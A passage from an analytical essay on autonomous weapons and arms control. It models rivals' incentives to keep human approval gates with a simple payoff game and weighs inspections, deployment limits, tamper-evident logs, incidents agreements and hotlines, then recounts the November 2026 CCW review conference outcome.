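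North Korea's law lets nobody but Kim decide while he is alive and in command, but it provides for retaliation without waiting for him if an enemy tries to kill him. A leader's wish for control can therefore preserve human approval in peacetime and still lead to a plan to bypass it in the first minutes of a war.

The consequences of a mistake can also change while the weapon stays the same. A destroyer fighting off Houthi missiles in the Red Sea is already in combat, so a mistaken shot at an empty patch of sky wastes ammunition. The same ship might use the same automatic setting near Chinese aircraft during a standoff over Taiwan, where a mistaken shot could start a war. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised ship defenses from senior review in both places, so the captain must account for the difference in risk, under whatever orders apply.

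## Whether rivals could agree to slower systems and check compliance

Even if two rival governments both want slower weapons, each has to believe that the other will keep its weapons slow too. A simple game with invented payoffs shows how much trust this takes. Each state either keeps its human gate or drops it, and the table gives the payoff to the state that is choosing.

| State's choice | If the rival keeps its gate | If the rival drops its gate |
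|---|---|---|
| Keep the gate | 3 | 0 |
| Drop the gate | 2 + s | 1 |

Both states are safer if both keep their gates than if both drop them. The gain from being the only fast side is s.

If a state puts the chance that its rival keeps its gate at p, keeping its own gate earns 3p on average, and dropping it earns (2 + s)p + (1 − p). Keeping is at least as good when

p ≥ 1/(2 − s)

At s = 0, a state keeps its gate if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. This threshold rises to 67 percent at s = 0.5 and 91 percent at s = 0.9. At s = 1, a state whose rival complies does equally well by cheating or complying, so any doubt about the rival makes it cheat. Above 1, a state cheats even if it is certain that its rival will comply, so no agreement holds without penalties.

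The two states may also have different values of s. Suppose one leads in military software and has an s of 1.2, while its rival has an s of 0. The rival would keep its gate if the leader did, but it can see that the leader won't. Both therefore drop their gates and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by keeping them.

A penalty for cheating can make the agreement hold. If the rival has an even chance of catching the leader and can then impose a loss of 2, the leader faces an average penalty of 1 for cheating. The leader will then keep its gate if it is at least 56 percent sure that its rival will comply. But the rival has to catch the cheating in peacetime, because a state that discovers it only when missiles land on its airfields may have no means left to punish the cheater.

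Governments can also make betrayal less damaging. If the slower side's forces are protected well enough that a state keeping its gate alone gets 0.5 instead of 0, the trust required at s = 0.5 falls from 67 to 50 percent. If that state gets 1, it does as well as it would by dropping its gate too, so a state with an s below 1 can keep its gate whatever it expects its rival to do. A nuclear power with well-hidden submarines is close to this position, which may be why several nuclear powers have promised human control over launch without asking to inspect other countries' systems.

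### What inspectors can see

Arms control inspectors usually count objects. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, they could visit a missile base and count the warheads on a missile of their choice. A human approval step may be only a software setting, which the crew could change the day after an inspection. To read the whole program, inspectors would need access that no military would give a rival, because the rival could also learn from the code how to fool the weapon.

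An imperfect inspection can still help if the two sides already have some trust. Suppose a government thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to keep its gate, and an inspection then finds nothing wrong.

| Share of cheaters the inspection would catch | Trust after a clean result | Enough at s = 0.5? | Enough at s = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 63 percent | No | No |
| 50 percent | 75 percent | Yes | No |
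| 90 percent | 94 percent | Yes | Yes |

Inspecting a software setting would probably catch few cheaters. Governments that want an agreement therefore have to check something harder to change than software, or reduce s so that they need less trust.

### Limits on hardware and deployment

Rivals can check distance more easily than software, and keeping their forces apart makes quick decisions less valuable. Suppose two drone swarms fly at 100 kilometers an hour. If they are 1 kilometer apart, either can reach the other in 36 seconds, and a side that waits two minutes for human approval may lose its swarm. If an agreement keeps them 50 kilometers apart, the flight takes half an hour, and a two-minute wait hardly matters. This reduces s without either side having to inspect the other's code. A cruise missile, though, can cross 50 kilometers in less than three minutes, so ships and missile launchers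 would have to be kept much farther apart. Small drones are also easy to hide near a border.

States have accepted limits like this before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including some that could have reached their targets within minutes. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of fielding a missile with a banned range. Russia denied this, so the two governments disagreed about what a weapon could do even though the limit applied to hardware.

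Engineers could also build the requirement for human approval into the weapon. A launcher might fire only after somebody turned a key in a box that inspectors had sealed. The owner could break the seals and remove the boxes in a war, but if each box took one technician two hours, 50 technicians would need 20 hours to convert 500 launchers. The same change now takes seconds, and the rival might notice one that takes 20 hours.

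Removing the gate would then resemble the mobilizations of 1914 and carry the same risk. A government that saw its rival's technicians breaking seals in a crisis could conclude that an attack was coming and start breaking its own. Sealed boxes would also be less suitable for drones at the front than for ships and missile launchers, because the drones have to keep working when jamming cuts the link to the operator.

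### Logs that a rival can check afterwards

A weapon could record each target it proposed, what the operator saw, and who approved the shot and when. To make later tampering detectable, the owner could give its rival a digital fingerprint of each record as soon as the record was created, a short code that reveals nothing about the record but no longer matches if anybody edits it. After an incident, the owner would hand over the full record and the rival would check it against the code.

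Logs could show that human approval was only a formality. If one operator approved 300 shots in an hour, the recorded times would show an average of 12 seconds for each. Logs would also help a government prove that a shot was an accident, if it was willing to reveal what its sensors had detected.

Logs are much less useful against a planned attack. A perfect record from last year's patrols doesn't show what the same weapons will do at the start of a war, and a government could keep some weapons out of the system. Logs can build trust slowly, but they don't reduce s.

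### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Governments can also regulate how machines behave near each other, regardless of whether a person or a machine gave the order. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after their warships had been shadowing and harassing each other at close range. In May 1967, the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The agreement required crews to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss what had gone wrong. Neither side had to give up a ship or open its weapons to inspection,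 and each crew could see whether the other complied.

Horowitz's version of the agreement would create a forum for sharing information about deployed weapons that use machine learning. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. Such an agreement might also set a minimum distance between uncrewed ships or require a drone that loses contact with its operator to turn away.

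Rules like these would mainly reduce the risk of a flash war. In the earlier example, two automated forces faced each other for ten days, and the chance that at least one would fire by mistake was 38 percent. If a distance rule kept them out of each other's range for nine of those days, the chance would fall to about 5 percent.

An incidents agreement would hardly change s, because a state planning a surprise attack can follow every rule until the attack begins. Such an agreement also can't stop a government that wants a confrontation. In 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. But a state that signs gives up very little speed, so it can join without much trust, and regular meetings may build more trust.

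Horowitz also suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning, where he thinks even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding an inadvertent war. Such agreements would apply to the steps before a launch decision, which China's public promises don't clearly cover. Compliance would be much harder to check than the behavior of ships, because early warning work happens in bunkers.

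### Hotlines and separate command systems

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first long message offering a settlement. The two governments set up a hotline the next year. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading toward the area were only going to investigate.

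A hotline may prevent a second clash between two swarms, though it can't stop a first one that happens within seconds. It helps a government keep its rival's trust after an accident, but only if the rival answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Two militaries could agree beforehand that their automated units would pull back and hold fire for ten minutes after any exchange of shots, to give leaders time to talk. Unlike the trading pause that helped end the Flash Crash, this one could leave one side holding fire while the other kept shooting.

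Separating nuclear from conventional command systems would make a fast conventional attack less frightening. The same equipment often serves both. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles but also detected the conventional missiles Iran fired at a base in Iraq in 2020. An enemy that disabled them to win a conventional battle would also blind the United States to a nuclear attack. With separate systems, the victim could lose its conventional network and still be confident it could retaliate. In the game, this raises the payoff to a side that keeps the agreement when the other breaks it, so both sides need less trust to comply.

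Separating nuclear from conventional command networks is expensive, and a rival would find it hard to confirm that no hidden links remain. Separation could even increase the gain from speed in a conventional war. A government may hesitate to attack a network today because it also carries nuclear orders, and it would have less reason to hesitate if the network carried only conventional ones.

### The November 2026 review conference

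Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as a 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Before the review conference in Geneva, a group of government experts spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. As the group neared its deadline in September, the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington preferred something closer to guidelines,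 and Russia, India and Turkey supported that view.

On October 29, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of binding rules (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

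Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a draft protocol within a year. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee, proposed a slower timetable. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, compares these proposals with the American one and the final document.

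| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An "instrument" of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference opened on November 16 with a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from the perspective of an organization that wants a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, states were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions".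 Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The experts must now write this instrument by consensus. They will meet on March 1–5 and from August 30 to September 3, 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. Their report to the members' 2028 meeting will recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which asked only for elements of an instrument, but every member can still veto binding rules. The Associated Press reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that others might view it less favorably. According to Jurist, the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate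 to negotiate.

### Fear of being slower or hope of being faster

The United States has at times expressed a similar concern about complying when others do not. Breaking Defense (2023) described American policy as reflecting a fear that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that complied. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also shows that his department worries a great deal about moving too slowly.

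In its paper for the conference, the United States argued instead that states can update a non-binding document more easily and apply it at once, that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. A government might not admit in a UN paper that it feared a rival's speed. But fear of being the only one to comply doesn't fully explain why the United States opposed negotiations, because it could have let them go ahead and refused to join the protocol until Russia and China did. It probably also disliked the pressure that a treaty would create, including on allies whose forces fight alongside its own.

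Russia's objections had even less to do with speed. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a transcript of the preparatory meeting, shows Russia's delegate complaining that observers made politicized accusations against member states. He pointed to meetings in 2022 and 2023, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia also argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defense interests. These complaints may be sincere or a convenient way to delay.

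Some opponents may hope to be faster than their rivals. A state that expects to be slower should welcome an agreement that slows both sides, while one that expects to lead has more to lose. The Associated Press reported that Russia and the United States, like other leading developers of AI weapons, want fewer restrictions. Pakistan, which has long called for a ban, told the conference that its decision would determine whether the convention remained credible. India, Pakistan's larger and richer rival, has sided with the United States. North Korea and Belarus don't fit the pattern, since both also voted no and neither leads in AI.

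Even a binding protocol might do little to slow an automation race. The convention's members designed it to protect civilians and soldiers from particular weapons, not to prevent surprise attacks. The elements that the conference endorsed call for limits on the target types, area and duration of an autonomous attack, and for a way to switch the weapon off where feasible. Such limits could keep some machines from meeting unexpectedly. But the elements exclude weapons for which a person has chosen the specific target and the time of the attack. Software like Maven could therefore continue to speed up targeting as long as people made those choices. Nuclear warning systems would also fall outside the rules, and the convention has no inspectors.

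Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as Løvold recommends. Opponents of antipersonnel mines did this in 1997 and produced a treaty that most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Although mines don't speed up decisions, the treaty bound Russia's neighbors to a ban that Russia hadn't accepted. In 2025, with Russia still fighting in Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.
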